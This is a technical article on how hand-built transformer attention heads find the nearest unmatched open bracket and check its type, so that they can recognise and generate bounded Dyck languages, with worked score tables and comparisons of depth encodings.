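# Attention heads that find the nearest unmatched open bracket and check its type

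## Nested brackets, stacks and what an attention head can select

A string of brackets is correctly nested when every open bracket has a later close bracket of the same type and no two pairs cross. Compilers check program code for this, and linguists use such strings as a simple model of nested clauses. The check is also a standard test problem for the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's language models. The textbook method keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. A transformer has no such list, but it has attention heads, which let each position in a text draw information from other positions. If one head can find the most recent unmatched open bracket for every position, then at each close bracket the rest of the network only has to compare the types of the two brackets.

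Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, designed two networks for nested brackets by hand, without training. One finds the open bracket by its nesting depth and needs two layers. The other cancels matched pairs from the inside out, one level of nesting per layer. Understanding either network requires a few definitions from formal language theory and a fairly exact picture of what an attention head computes.

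### Bracket languages and the stack

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket, with no limit on nesting depth. A string in Dyck-k is either empty or an open bracket of some type, followed by a string in Dyck-k, the close bracket of that type, and another string in Dyck-k. Dyck-k matters beyond brackets because of a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) restates it. Every context-free language (the class that linguists and compiler writers use to describe nested structure) can be built from some Dyck-k by intersecting it with a language that a finite-state machine can recognise, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string.

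To check a string by machine, one reads it once from left to right with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. An open bracket goes onto the stack (a push). A close bracket takes the last bracket off (a pop), and the checker compares the two types. The string fails if the types differ, if a close bracket arrives when the stack is empty, or if brackets remain on the stack at the end. The string `()[()]`, which has two types of bracket and serves as the running example from here on, passes:

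| Position | Symbol | Action | Stack afterwards | Depth | Symbols that may come next, if depth may not exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | push | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| 2 | `)` | pop `(`, types agree | empty | 0 | `(` `[` end |
| 3 | `[` | push | `[` | 1 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 4 | `(` | push | `[(` | 2 | `)` |
| 5 | `)` | pop `(`, types agree | `[` | 1 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 6 | `]` | pop `[`, types agree | empty | 0 | `(` `[` end |

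Depth is the number of open brackets minus the number of close brackets up to and including a position, so the example has depths 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. As long as the checker has found no error, depth equals the height of the stack. The stack top is the most recent unclosed open bracket. It changes as the checker reads, so it is easy to use the stack top from the wrong position. To judge the `)` at position 5, the checker needs the stack top after position 4, which is the `(` at position 4. To determine what may follow position 5, it needs the stack top after position 5, which is the `[` at position 3.

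With a single type of bracket, a string is correct if and only if its depth never falls below 0 and ends at 0. With two types, a string can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, `()[(])` has the same depths as the running example, but it is wrong because `(` is on top of the stack when the `]` at position 5 is read. A network for several types therefore needs to recover which bracket is on top, or some substitute for that information.

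*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(k,D), which contains the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. The running example belongs to Dyck-(2,2) but not to Dyck-(2,1). For k = 2 and D = 2, only seven stacks are possible (one empty, two of height one, four of height two), so a machine with finitely many states can recognize the language, whereas Dyck-k needs a memory that grows without limit. Strobl and colleagues note that Dyck-(k,D) is also star-free. Star-free languages are the finite-state languages that can be described without counting in cycles, such as telling odd from even.

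### What one layer computes

A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers. Yao and colleagues represent each bracket with a few bits for its type and an openness bit, which is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for a close bracket. Attention on its own ignores order, so information about order has to come from masking or from a positional encoding, numbers that depend only on the symbol's position. The network combines this encoding with the symbol's vector. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position, while Yao and colleagues use i/n for position i in a string of length n.

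An attention head then applies three linear maps to every vector, and calls the results the query, the key and the value. The query at position i and the key at position j give a score, their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. In softmax attention, the kind that real transformers use, the head turns the scores into weights and returns a weighted average of the values:

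$$s_{ij} = \text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\text{value}_j .$$

(The standard version also divides each score by the square root of the key's length. In a hand-built network the linear maps can absorb that factor.)

Masking restricts which positions a head can attend to. Under future masking, also called causal masking, position i gives every later position a score of minus infinity, so those positions get zero weight. A strict mask also excludes position i itself. Past masking excludes earlier positions instead. Language models that generate text from left to right use future masking throughout.

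Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which returns the value of the single highest-scoring position. When several positions share the top score, a tie rule picks one, usually the leftmost or rightmost. Average-hard attention instead returns the average of the values at all the tied positions.

The choice of attention type matters even in the running example. At position 5, under future masking, a head whose score is the openness bit gives positions 1 to 5 the scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Softmax then puts about 0.27 of the weight on each of the three open brackets and about 0.10 on each close bracket. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, each open bracket gets almost exactly a third. In general, as scores grow, softmax approaches average-hard attention rather than selecting one position. Hard attention returns position 1 with the leftmost rule and position 4 with the rightmost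 rule. The stack top after position 5 is at position 3, and none of these heads isolates it. However, position 3 is the latest open bracket whose depth equals the depth at position 5, and the two-layer construction uses that fact to compute a score.

Hard attention is an idealisation, since softmax gives every visible position some weight. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, defended it by citing studies of trained transformers in which heads often concentrate on one or a few positions. Strobl and colleagues cite an argument that average-hard attention is the more realistic approximation. The difference matters because a head that averages over the whole prefix, unlike one that returns a single position, can measure what fraction of the prefix consists of open brackets.

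A feed-forward network follows attention and processes each position separately. It applies a linear map plus a constant, sets negative numbers to zero, and applies another linear map plus a constant. These steps can compute simple logic. For example, given two bits a and b, max(a + b − 1, 0) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Residual connections add a block's input back to its output, so information such as the bracket's type carries over from layer to layer.

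Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. This removes any positive factor common to all the coordinates, so (3, −3) and (0.3, −0.3) both become (1, −1). That is useful when a head has computed the right quantity divided by an unwanted positive factor. Practical implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the removal only approximate, especially for very small vectors. Some proofs set that constant to zero.

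Precision is the number of bits used to store each number in the network. A proof that allows exact real numbers can implicitly give one coordinate unlimited memory. With b bits, a number can take at most 2^b values, so a single number needs log₂ n bits to distinguish n positions, or 10 bits for 1,024 positions. If the number of bits is constant, the equal weights of an averaging head all round down to zero in a long enough string. Precision that grows like log n is therefore a common assumption.

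### Recognition and generation

The two tasks for such a network are recognition and generation. In recognition, the network processes a whole string, and its output at one agreed position, usually the last, indicates whether the string belongs to the language. In generation, the network outputs, after every prefix, the set of symbols that may legally come next.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, define the set of legal next symbols. After a prefix u, the set contains each symbol a for which some continuation v makes the string u a v a member of the language, and it contains the end symbol if u is itself a member. For Dyck-(k,D), every open bracket is legal if the depth is below D, the close bracket that matches the stack top is legal if the depth is above 0, and the end symbol is legal if the depth is 0. The last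 column of the table follows these rules with D = 2. After position 4 the depth has reached this limit, so only the matching close bracket is legal.

A language model produces probabilities rather than a set of strings, so the definition of generation needs a threshold. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model generates a language if there is some ε > 0 such that the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol, given the symbols before it, has probability at least ε. They put the condition on single symbols because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, however good the model is. They acknowledge that, oddly, this definition lets one model generate several languages, depending on the choice of ε. Yao and colleagues adopt the same definition.

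A network that gets every next-symbol set right also decides membership in the language. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, this is because a string is in the language exactly when each of its symbols, including the end symbol, is legal at its position. This works even for a network trained only on correct strings. Everything before the first illegal symbol in a wrong string is the beginning of some correct string, so the network's set at that point is right and excludes that symbol. In `()[(])`, the first illegal symbol is the `]` at position 5, where the only legal symbol under D = 2 is `)`.

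The equivalence is logical, and researchers disagree about how far experiments can rely on it. Butoi and colleagues object that results about which languages a machine can handle concern recognisers, and that prediction tasks resemble recognition only informally. They train networks to classify strings as correct or incorrect, and make half of the candidate negative examples by randomly editing correct strings. Altabaa and colleagues chose next-symbol sets for their bracket experiments because it is hard to design incorrect strings that a network can't detect through some shortcut. With next-symbol sets, an outside program can check the string symbol by symbol and stop at the first error, while a recogniser has to combine the results of all those checks into a single answer itself.

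### Why the depth has a ceiling

Researchers study the bounded language because Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise Dyck-k when nesting is unlimited, even with one type of bracket. Yao and colleagues bounded the depth and showed that, for every k and D, some hard-attention network recognises Dyck-(k,D). They justified the bound by pointing to natural languages, where centre-embedding, a clause in the middle of another clause as in "the rat the cat chased escaped", rarely goes beyond three levels. The evidence comes largely from Karlsson (2007), *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, which analysed 119 multiple centre-embeddings from seven European languages and found a maximum of three levels in writing and practically no multiple embedding in speech. A collection of that size cannot show that a fourth level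 is impossible, but it does show that deep nesting is rare, which is enough to support the argument.

Hahn's proof also shows why a depth limit helps. It fixes a small fraction of the input symbols so that they capture the attention of every head, and the network's output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string. For brackets, Hahn first sets the opening fifth of the string to `(` and the closing fifth to `)`. The middle can still make the string valid or invalid, but almost none of it affects the network's output. A fixed depth limit D rules out this first step, because a long enough run of open brackets exceeds any D. More generally, D + 1 consecutive open brackets anywhere put a string outside Dyck-(k,D), and Hahn's method does not work for languages in which a few symbols can force rejection. Altabaa and colleagues later compared seven theories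 of what transformers can do, and the three that model attention as hard all classify bounded nesting as easy and unbounded nesting as difficult.

Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. If the network's operations are smooth enough, changing one symbol before the last in a string of length n shifts the final output by an amount of order 1/n. On long strings, the predicted probabilities for the next bracket must then stay a fixed distance from the best possible ones. This doesn't rule out a network that always gives the correct close bracket slightly more probability than the alternatives. The smoothness assumption also fails for layer normalisation without its small constant.

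## Finding the bracket by depth and recency

The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues needs to find the top of the stack after each position. Its matching head can attend to all earlier symbols, including brackets that have already been closed, so it has to identify the right symbol by its properties. It is enough to look for the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

### The selection rule

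Let d(i) be the depth at position i in a prefix whose depth never falls below 0. If d(i) is at least 1, the top of the stack after position i is the most recent open bracket at or before i with depth d(i).

To prove this, let j be the position of the bracket on top of the stack after position i. When the checker pushed that bracket, the stack reached height d(j). After position i, the same brackets are still beneath it, because none of them could be removed before it, so d(i) = d(j). Now suppose there is another open bracket at a position m, after j and no later than i. The bracket at j is still on the stack when the checker pushes the one at m, so d(m) is at least d(j) + 1. Therefore, j is the position of the latest open bracket up to i with depth d(i).

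The proof doesn't use bracket types. The mismatched string `()[(])` has the same depths as the running example `()[()]`, and the rule picks the same positions in both. A network can therefore find the bracket first and compare types afterwards.

The rule matches the usual way of storing a stack, as an array with one cell for each level of nesting. An open bracket at depth d writes its type into cell d, replacing what was there. A close bracket writes nothing and moves a pointer down by one. The top of the stack is the last type written to the cell at the pointer. Attention can't overwrite anything, so every earlier write to a cell stays visible, and the head has to choose the latest.

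The first five symbols of the running example, `()[()`, show that each condition is needed. Their depths are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1, and the stack top after position 5 is the `[` at position 3.

- Without the depth condition, the latest open bracket is the `(` at position 4, which the fifth symbol has just closed.
- Without recency, the open brackets at positions 1 and 3 tie, since both have depth 1. Hard attention with the leftmost tie rule would return position 1, which closed at position 2. Average-hard attention would return a blend of a round and a square bracket.
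- Without the openness bit, the latest position with depth 1 is position 5 itself, a close bracket.

The third failure occurs at every close bracket, because a position always has the same depth as itself. A strict mask, which stops position i from attending to itself, doesn't fix this. In `[()()`, the fifth symbol has depth 1, and the latest earlier position with that depth is the `)` at position 3.

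Counting depth differently fixes this problem. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its bracket program gives an open bracket the depth after it, as above, but gives a close bracket the depth before it, so matching brackets have the same depth. The five symbols then have depths 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. The pointer after position 5 is still at 1, and the latest symbol with depth 1 is the `[` at position 3, so the search doesn't need to check whether the symbol is open. A program in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) also searches without this check. For each close bracket, it finds the nearest bracket to the left with the same depth, then checks that this is an open bracket of the same type.

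Recency also has a substitute. The RASP program numbers the brackets at each depth in order of appearance, and the partner of a close bracket is the open bracket with the same depth and the preceding number. This works because the brackets at any one depth alternate between open and close. In the full running example, the depths under this convention are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4. The `]` at position 6 has depth 1 and number 4, so its partner is the `[` at position 3, which has depth 1 and number 3. According to *Thinking Like Transformers*, an operation that picks the best of several matching positions makes the numbering unnecessary and saves a layer and two heads. A recency term in the attention score also makes this selection.

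### A direction for every depth

Yao and colleagues compute depth in the first layer. One head gives all visible positions equal weight and averages the value +1 for each open bracket and −1 for each close bracket, so its output at position i is d(i)/i. At position 5 of the running example this is (1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/5 = 1/5, and at position 3 it is 1/3, although both positions have depth 1. The feed-forward network therefore has to remove the division by i. It uses the number 1/i, which an extra head or an extra positional encoding can supply, to form four numbers: d(i)/i, (D + 2 − d(i))/i, and the negatives of both. Their mean is zero, so layer normalisation only rescales them, which cancels the common factor 1/i. The network then discards the two negative numbers and rescales the other two to a vector of length one. This vector is the depth code:

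$$\mathbf{c}(d) = (\cos\theta(d),\ \sin\theta(d)), \qquad \theta(d) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{d}{D+2-d}\right).$$

The code for depth d is the unit vector in the direction of (D + 2 − d, d). For D = 2, the codes for depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 have angles of 0°, 18.4°, 45° and 71.6°. The first three codes are (1, 0), (0.949, 0.316) and (0.707, 0.707).

Depth must be encoded as a direction because an attention score is a dot product. If the query were the number d(i) and the key the number d(j), the score would be their product, which is largest for the deepest bracket rather than the one at equal depth. At position 5 of the example, the scores would be 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, and the already closed bracket at position 4 would score highest. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its maximum of 1 only when they point in the same direction.

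A one-hot vector could encode depth instead, with a 1 in the coordinate for that depth and 0 elsewhere. Equal depths would then score 1 and unequal depths 0, which separates them clearly. However, the vector would need at least D + 1 coordinates, while the depth code needs two for any D. With the depth code, the number of coordinates per position depends only on the number of bracket types, k, and grows like log k.

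The drawback is that all the codes lie within a quarter of a circle, so neighbouring depths have similar directions. Yao and colleagues state that a gap remains, with the dot product below 1 − 1/(10D²) for any two different depths from 0 to D + 1.

A short calculation confirms it. Let N = D + 2 and take two different depths d and e. Their codes are the directions of (N − d, d) and (N − e, e), and neither of these vectors is longer than N. The sine of the angle φ between them is

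$$\sin\varphi = \frac{|(N-d)\,e-(N-e)\,d|}{\text{product of the lengths}} = \frac{N\,|d-e|}{\text{product of the lengths}} \ \ge\ \frac{N}{N^2} = \frac{1}{D+2}.$$

1 − cos φ equals sin²φ/(1 + cos φ), which is at least half of sin²φ, so the dot product falls short of 1 by at least 1/(2(D + 2)²). That is more than 1/(10D²) when D ≥ 2. For D = 1, the two closest codes are those for depths 0 and 1, and their dot product falls short of 1 by 0.106, just over the required 0.1.

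### Query, key and score

The matching head is in the second layer. Its query at position i and its key at position j have four coordinates each:

$$\text{query}_i = (20D^2\,\mathbf{c}(d(i)),\ 1,\ 2), \qquad \text{key}_j = (\mathbf{c}(d(j)),\ j/n,\ o_j),$$

where n is the length of the string and o is the openness bit. Their dot product is the score:

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\;\mathbf{c}(d(i))\cdot\mathbf{c}(d(j)) \;+\; \frac{j}{n} \;+\; 2\,o_j .$$

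The three terms correspond to the three conditions of the selection rule. The value is the whole vector at position j, so the head returns the selected bracket's type along with everything else stored there. A second head copies position i's vector, and the feed-forward network receives both vectors.

The correct open bracket, at position j*, scores 20D² + 2 + j*/n, which is more than 20D² + 2. It has three kinds of competitor.

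A position with the wrong depth loses more than 20D² × 1/(10D²) = 2 on the first term. The other two terms add at most 2 + 1, even if the position is an open bracket at the end of the string, so its score stays below 20D² + 1.

A close bracket with the right depth gets the full 20D² from the first term but nothing from the openness bit. Its recency term is at most 1, so it scores at most 20D² + 1.

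The selection rule implies that every other open bracket with the right depth comes earlier in the string, so it differs from the right bracket only in having a lower recency term. Two open brackets of equal depth always have a close bracket between them, so they are at least two positions apart and their recency terms differ by at least 2/n.

The nearest unmatched open bracket therefore has the single highest score, so hard attention selects it under any tie-breaking rule.

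For position 5 of the running example, with n = 6 and D = 2, the factor 20D² is 80. The query has depth 1, and the dot product of its code with the codes for depths 0, 1 and 2 is 0.9487, 1 and 0.8944. Leaving out the start token, a special symbol placed before the string, the scores are:

| Position j | Symbol | Depth | 80 × dot product | j/n | 2 × openness bit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
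| 1 | `(` | 1 | 80.00 | 0.17 | 2 | 82.17 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 75.89 | 0.33 | 0 | 76.23 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | 80.00 | 0.50 | 2 | **82.50** |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 71.55 | 0.67 | 2 | 74.22 |
| 5 | `)` | 1 | 80.00 | 0.83 | 0 | 80.83 |

The `[` at position 3 scores highest. The wrong choices from the earlier list score lower by very different amounts. The bracket at position 4 trails by more than 8 points, the close bracket at position 5 by 1.67, and the `(` at position 1, which was closed long ago, by only 0.33, or 2/n. In a string of 1,000 symbols, this last margin can be as small as 0.002. The size of the margin doesn't matter for hard attention, but softmax weights depend on it.

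The 20 and 2 in the query could be smaller. With 10D² in place of 20D² and an openness weight of 1 in place of 2, a wrong depth would lower a position's score by more than 1, and being a close bracket would lower it by exactly 1. The recency term can favor a later position by at most (n − 1)/n, so the correct bracket would still score highest, though by a smaller margin over the close brackets.

Depth and openness must outweigh recency. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of standard building blocks for hand-made transformers, gives a general recipe for favouring the latest of several tied positions. If every score below the maximum is lower by more than some gap γ, one can add γ times a term that grows with position and varies by no more than 1, such as j/n or −1/j. If the added term is any larger, a late position with the wrong content can outscore an early one with the right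 content. In the matching head, depth and openness together leave a gap of 2, and the recency term reduces it by at most 1.

Weighting recency too heavily can make the head choose the wrong position. If the recency term in the example were 6j/n instead of j/n, position 3 would score 80 + 3 + 2 = 85 and position 5 would tie it with 80 + 5 + 0 = 85. At 7j/n, the close bracket at position 5 would score higher.

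### The empty stack

When the depth returns to 0, the selection rule has no candidate, because every open bracket in a valid prefix has depth at least 1. Hard attention still returns a position. At position 6 of the running example, the `]` at that position has the best score among the six brackets, 80 + 1 + 0 = 81. The feed-forward network would then receive the type of a bracket that is irrelevant to the next symbol.

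Yao and colleagues avoid this with a start token that has an openness bit of 1, so it acts as an open bracket that no close bracket matches. If it has depth 0 and position 0, its score at position 6 is 80 + 0 + 2 = 82, which is higher than the 81 of the `]`. The head thus returns the start token exactly when the stack is empty, and the feed-forward network then allows the end symbol instead of a close bracket. At greater depths, the start token scores lower because its depth is wrong. At position 5 it scores 77.89, well below the `[`.

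The start token's openness bit is 1, so the first layer's rule of +1 for open symbols would count it as a bracket and raise every depth by one, including its own. This doesn't affect the head's comparison, which only checks whether two depths are equal. The depth code can also represent the extra level, since the angle takes a separate value for every depth up to D + 1. Giving the start token the value 0 in the first layer would instead leave the depths unchanged.

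The start token is also useful in the first layer. If a head gives equal weight to all visible positions, and the start token has the value 1 while every other symbol has the value 0, the average is 1/i, where i is the number of visible positions. The depth code requires this number. *The Transformer Cookbook* lists this as the standard way to obtain the reciprocal of a position without a special encoding.

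In recognition, a close bracket has to find the stack top before it, so the query uses the depth at i − 1.

### Unlimited nesting

The matching head uses the depth limit D in the angle θ(d) and in the factor 20D² that enlarges the gap between depths. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues remove the limit and generate Dyck-k, still with two layers. Depth is at most n in a string of length n, so they replace D with n. The angle becomes arctan(d/(n + 2 − d)), and the gap between different depths shrinks to 1/(10n²).

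The obvious next step would be to multiply the query by 20n², but a transformer can't do that. The factor 20D² is a fixed number inside the weight matrix, whereas n changes from one input to the next, and the weights have to stay the same. The construction therefore leaves the small gap alone and shrinks the recency term until it fits inside:

$$s_{ij} = 20\;\mathbf{c}(d(i))\cdot\mathbf{c}(d(j)) \;+\; \frac{j}{n^3} \;+\; 2\,o_j .$$

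The appendix omits the factor 20 from the displayed score but includes it in the query. The correct open bracket scores a little over 22. An open bracket with the wrong depth loses more than 20/(10n²) = 2/n² on the first term and gains at most n/n³ = 1/n² on the second, so it scores below 22 − 1/n². A close bracket scores at most 20 + 1/n². Among open brackets with the correct depth, the latest again scores highest, now by at least 2/n³.

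For position 5 of the running example, the scores become 22.0046, 19.8082, 22.0139, 21.6959 and 20.0231. The `[` at position 3 still has the highest score, but its margin over the closed `(` at position 1 has shrunk from 0.33 to 0.0093.

This version needs three positional encodings, i/n³, i/n and n. The first is the recency term. The third lets the first layer compute n/i, which replaces D/i when the feed-forward network forms the depth code. For this, Yao and colleagues use heads that average the constants n and 1. As written, each constant has the same value at every position, so the averages are n and 1. The heads produce n/i and 1/i if only one visible position, such as the start token, carries the value and the others carry 0.

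The encoding i/n is used for the rule about open brackets. Without a depth limit, an open bracket is always legal in Dyck-k, but a string that must end by position n also has to leave room for its close brackets. When the depth has reached the number of remaining positions, n − i, only a close bracket can follow. The network therefore has to test whether two numbers a and b are equal, and unequal ones may differ by only about 1/n². Layer normalisation can turn such a small difference into a clear yes or no, which an ordinary feed-forward network with fixed weights can't do. The network first computes the pair (p, max(0, 1/n² − p)), where p = max(0, a − b). If a equals b, the pair is (0, 1/n²). If a exceeds b by at least 1/n², the second number is 0 and the first is not. After normalisation, the two cases are easy to distinguish however large n is. A second pair tests b − a in the same way.

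This result doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem about hard attention, because the first layer averages over the whole prefix. Hahn's weaker bound for softmax attention doesn't apply either, because layer normalisation in this construction can magnify small differences by a factor of order n.

In practice, the margins are very small. The theorem lets the number of bits per value grow in proportion to log n, and telling apart scores that differ by 2/n³ takes roughly three times as many bits as telling apart n positions. Near 22, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about two millionths apart. The margin of 2/n³ is smaller than that for strings longer than about 100 symbols, so rounding can erase the difference between the right bracket and one that has already closed. With a depth limit of 2, the scores lie near 82 and the margin is 2/n, which 32-bit numbers can resolve for strings of more than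 100,000 symbols. Yao and colleagues expect that a network may not learn the version without a depth limit effectively.

### The same lookup for other kinds of memory

The array comparison suggests that the head could also find the latest write to any numbered memory cell. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) develops this use for transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. The network in the paper simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step the network writes down what the machine changed, so to determine a cell's current contents, it has to find the latest step that wrote to that cell.

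The first stage is the same as counting depth. A head averages the machine's moves of +1 and −1 and obtains its position on the tape, divided by the number of steps. To remove the division, Merrill and Sabharwal use what they call the layer-norm hash. It applies layer normalisation to the four numbers x/i, 1/i, −x/i and −1/i, and the result depends on x but not on i. For two numbers q and k, the dot product of their hashes is

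$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}} .$$

Setting this equal to 1 and squaring both sides gives (q − k)² = 0, so the dot product is 1 only when q and k are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Yao and colleagues with a related idea, used "in a more ad hoc way". The depth code pairs the depth d with D + 2 − d, so it depends on a maximum depth D, whereas the hash pairs its number with the constant 1 and needs no maximum.

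The ceiling does make large depths easier to tell apart. The hash of x is essentially the direction of the point (x, 1), and these directions get closer together as x grows. In the depth code, the first coordinate falls as the second rises, which spreads the directions over the whole quarter circle. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the hashes of i and i − 1 have a dot product of at most 1 − 1/(2i⁴). The gap, or 1 minus the dot product, is close to 1/(2i⁴) for large i, so between depths 99 and 100 it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. With the depth code and D = 100, the smallest gap between any two depths is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times as large.

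A smaller gap calls for a smaller recency term, and j/n would swamp this one. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a replacement from reciprocals of positions. From position 5 on, it is based on

$$\frac{6}{100\,i(i-1)(i-2)(i-3)},$$

which shrinks about as fast as the gap does and stays below 1/(2i⁴). The key contains this quantity with a minus sign, so that later positions score higher. Several heads working in parallel can supply the reciprocals, so the network needs neither the length n nor any positional encoding.

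*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses the hash in networks that imitate a computer with random-access memory, where a program can read any cell in one step. For whole numbers from 0 to T, the paper gives a gap between equal and unequal numbers of at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²), which is again of the order of 1/T⁴. A separate construction, with wider vectors and a fixed number of bits per coordinate, writes numbers in binary and assumes hard attention with the rightmost tie rule. Under that rule the latest match wins, so a matching head that had it could drop the recency term too.

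*The Transformer Cookbook* traces the hash back to both earlier papers and sets it beside other ways to look up a number by equality. Adding the depth code gives the following comparison, for whole numbers up to N:

| Encoding | Coordinates needed | Smallest gap between equal and unequal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector | about N | 1 |
| Random, nearly perpendicular vectors | order of log N | about 1/2, for a suitable choice of vectors |
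| Depth code | 2 | order of 1/N² |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | order of 1/N⁴ |
| Quadratic score | 2 | 1, but the keys contain numbers up to N² |

The quadratic score in the last row uses the query (q, 1) and the key (2k, −k²). Their dot product is 2qk − k², which equals q² − (q − k)², so it is greatest when k equals q. This score uses only two coordinates and has a wide gap. At position 5 of the running example, it would give the depths 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. However, the key must contain the depth and its square as plain numbers, while the first layer supplies the depth divided by the position. That divisor differs from key to key, so it would distort the comparison. Normalisation removes the divisor, which is why the depth code and the hash both use it despite the narrower gap.

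Both also depend on normalising only some of a position's coordinates. A standard transformer normalises the whole vector, so the bracket type and other stored values would affect the scale of the result. Yao and colleagues set those other coordinates to zero inside the feed-forward network before normalising, and the residual connection restores them afterwards. Merrill and Sabharwal instead add a linear map before each normalisation to select the coordinates it acts on. They call this a slight generalisation of the standard design.

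## Comparing the types and accepting or rejecting

Once the matching head has found the stack top, the feed-forward network at each position can use the position's own vector, which holds the depth code, and the stack top's vector, which holds the bracket's type. These are enough for generation, so the network of Yao and colleagues needs only two layers for that task. Recognition takes a third layer, because one error anywhere makes the whole string invalid and information about it must reach the last position.

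### Which symbols may come next

The network allows every open bracket if the depth is below D. It also allows the close bracket of the retrieved type or, if the head has found the start token, the end symbol. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which uses the same bounded language, notes that at most one close bracket is valid at any position. The lookup therefore only has to pick one of k close brackets, and the depth determines which other symbols are allowed.

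The network has to test whether the depth equals D. A feed-forward network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1, but it can come close enough with

$$\text{equal}(x, y) = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{|x-y|}{c},\ 0\right),$$

where |x − y| is max(x − y, 0) + max(y − x, 0). This gives the right answer as long as x and y are either equal or at least c apart. *The Transformer Cookbook* lists a gate of this form and warns against inputs that fall in between. The network applies its test to the sine coordinate of the depth code. With D = 2, depths 0 to 3 have the sines 0, 0.316, 0.707 and 0.949, so c = 0.2 is safe. The smallest gap shrinks like 1/D² as D grows, but D is fixed for any one network, and so is c. The raw output of the counting head would not do, since d(i)/i and D/i can differ by as little as 1/i, which falls below any fixed c in a long enough string.

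A final linear map then gives every symbol a score. Suppose the open and close brackets of each type share that type's L-bit binary code. The feed-forward network outputs the L bits of the retrieved type, their L complements, and one bit that is 1 if open brackets are legal. Each open bracket scores L times that last bit. Each close bracket scores the number of places where its code matches the retrieved one. The right type matches in all L places and any other type in at most L − 1, so legal symbols score L and illegal ones score less.

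The appendix needs a small repair here. It sets the retrieved code to all zeros when the stack is empty, so a close bracket whose own code is all zeros would count as legal. It also provides 2k scores, one per bracket, and none for the end symbol. Both problems disappear if the start and end tokens share the all-zero code and the end symbol gets a score in the same way as a close bracket. The code then has to distinguish k + 1 things, which takes log₂(k + 1) bits, rounded up. For two types, let `(` and `)` have the code 01, `[` and `]` the code 10, and the start and end tokens the code 00. With D = 2, the running example `()[()]` gets these scores, with the legal symbols in bold:

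| After position | Depth | Head finds | `(` and `[` | `)` | `]` | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | `(` | 0 | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | `[` | **2** | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | start token | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |

The table assumes that the string is not close to a maximum length, which would rule out further open brackets.

The definition of generation requires the probabilities of legal and illegal symbols to fall on opposite sides of a threshold ε. Suppose the linear map multiplies all scores by a constant β before the softmax. Every legal symbol has the top score among 2k + 1 symbols, so its probability is at least 1/(2k + 1). An illegal symbol scores at least β less than a legal one, so its probability is below e^(−β). With β = ln(2k + 1), the threshold ε = 1/(2k + 1) separates legal from illegal symbols after every prefix. For two bracket types (k = 2), β is about 1.6.

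### Testing two types for equality

Counting the places in which two codes agree is enough for ranking symbols. A recogniser needs a definite bit, 1 if the types are the same and 0 if they differ. Yao and colleagues build it from logic gates, each of which needs only sums and the operation of setting negative numbers to zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{NOT}(x) &= \max(1-x,\,0)\\
\text{AND}(x_1,\dots,x_m) &= \max(x_1+\dots+x_m-m+1,\,0)\\
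\text{OR}(x_1,\dots,x_m) &= \max\bigl(1-\max(1-x_1-\dots-x_m,\,0),\,0\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

Two bits a and b are equal when (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b) is 1. The appendix joins the tests for the separate bits with OR, so two types count as the same if any one bit agrees. If curly brackets had the code 11, the string `(}` would pass, because 01, the code for round brackets, has the same last bit. The error appears in both the conference version of Yao and colleagues' paper and the later revision. The repaired gate joins the bit tests with AND.

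A shorter form counts the places where the codes a and b differ:

$$\text{same}(a,b) = \max\!\left(1-\sum_{r=1}^{L}\bigl[\max(a_r-b_r,0)+\max(b_r-a_r,0)\bigr],\ 0\right).$$

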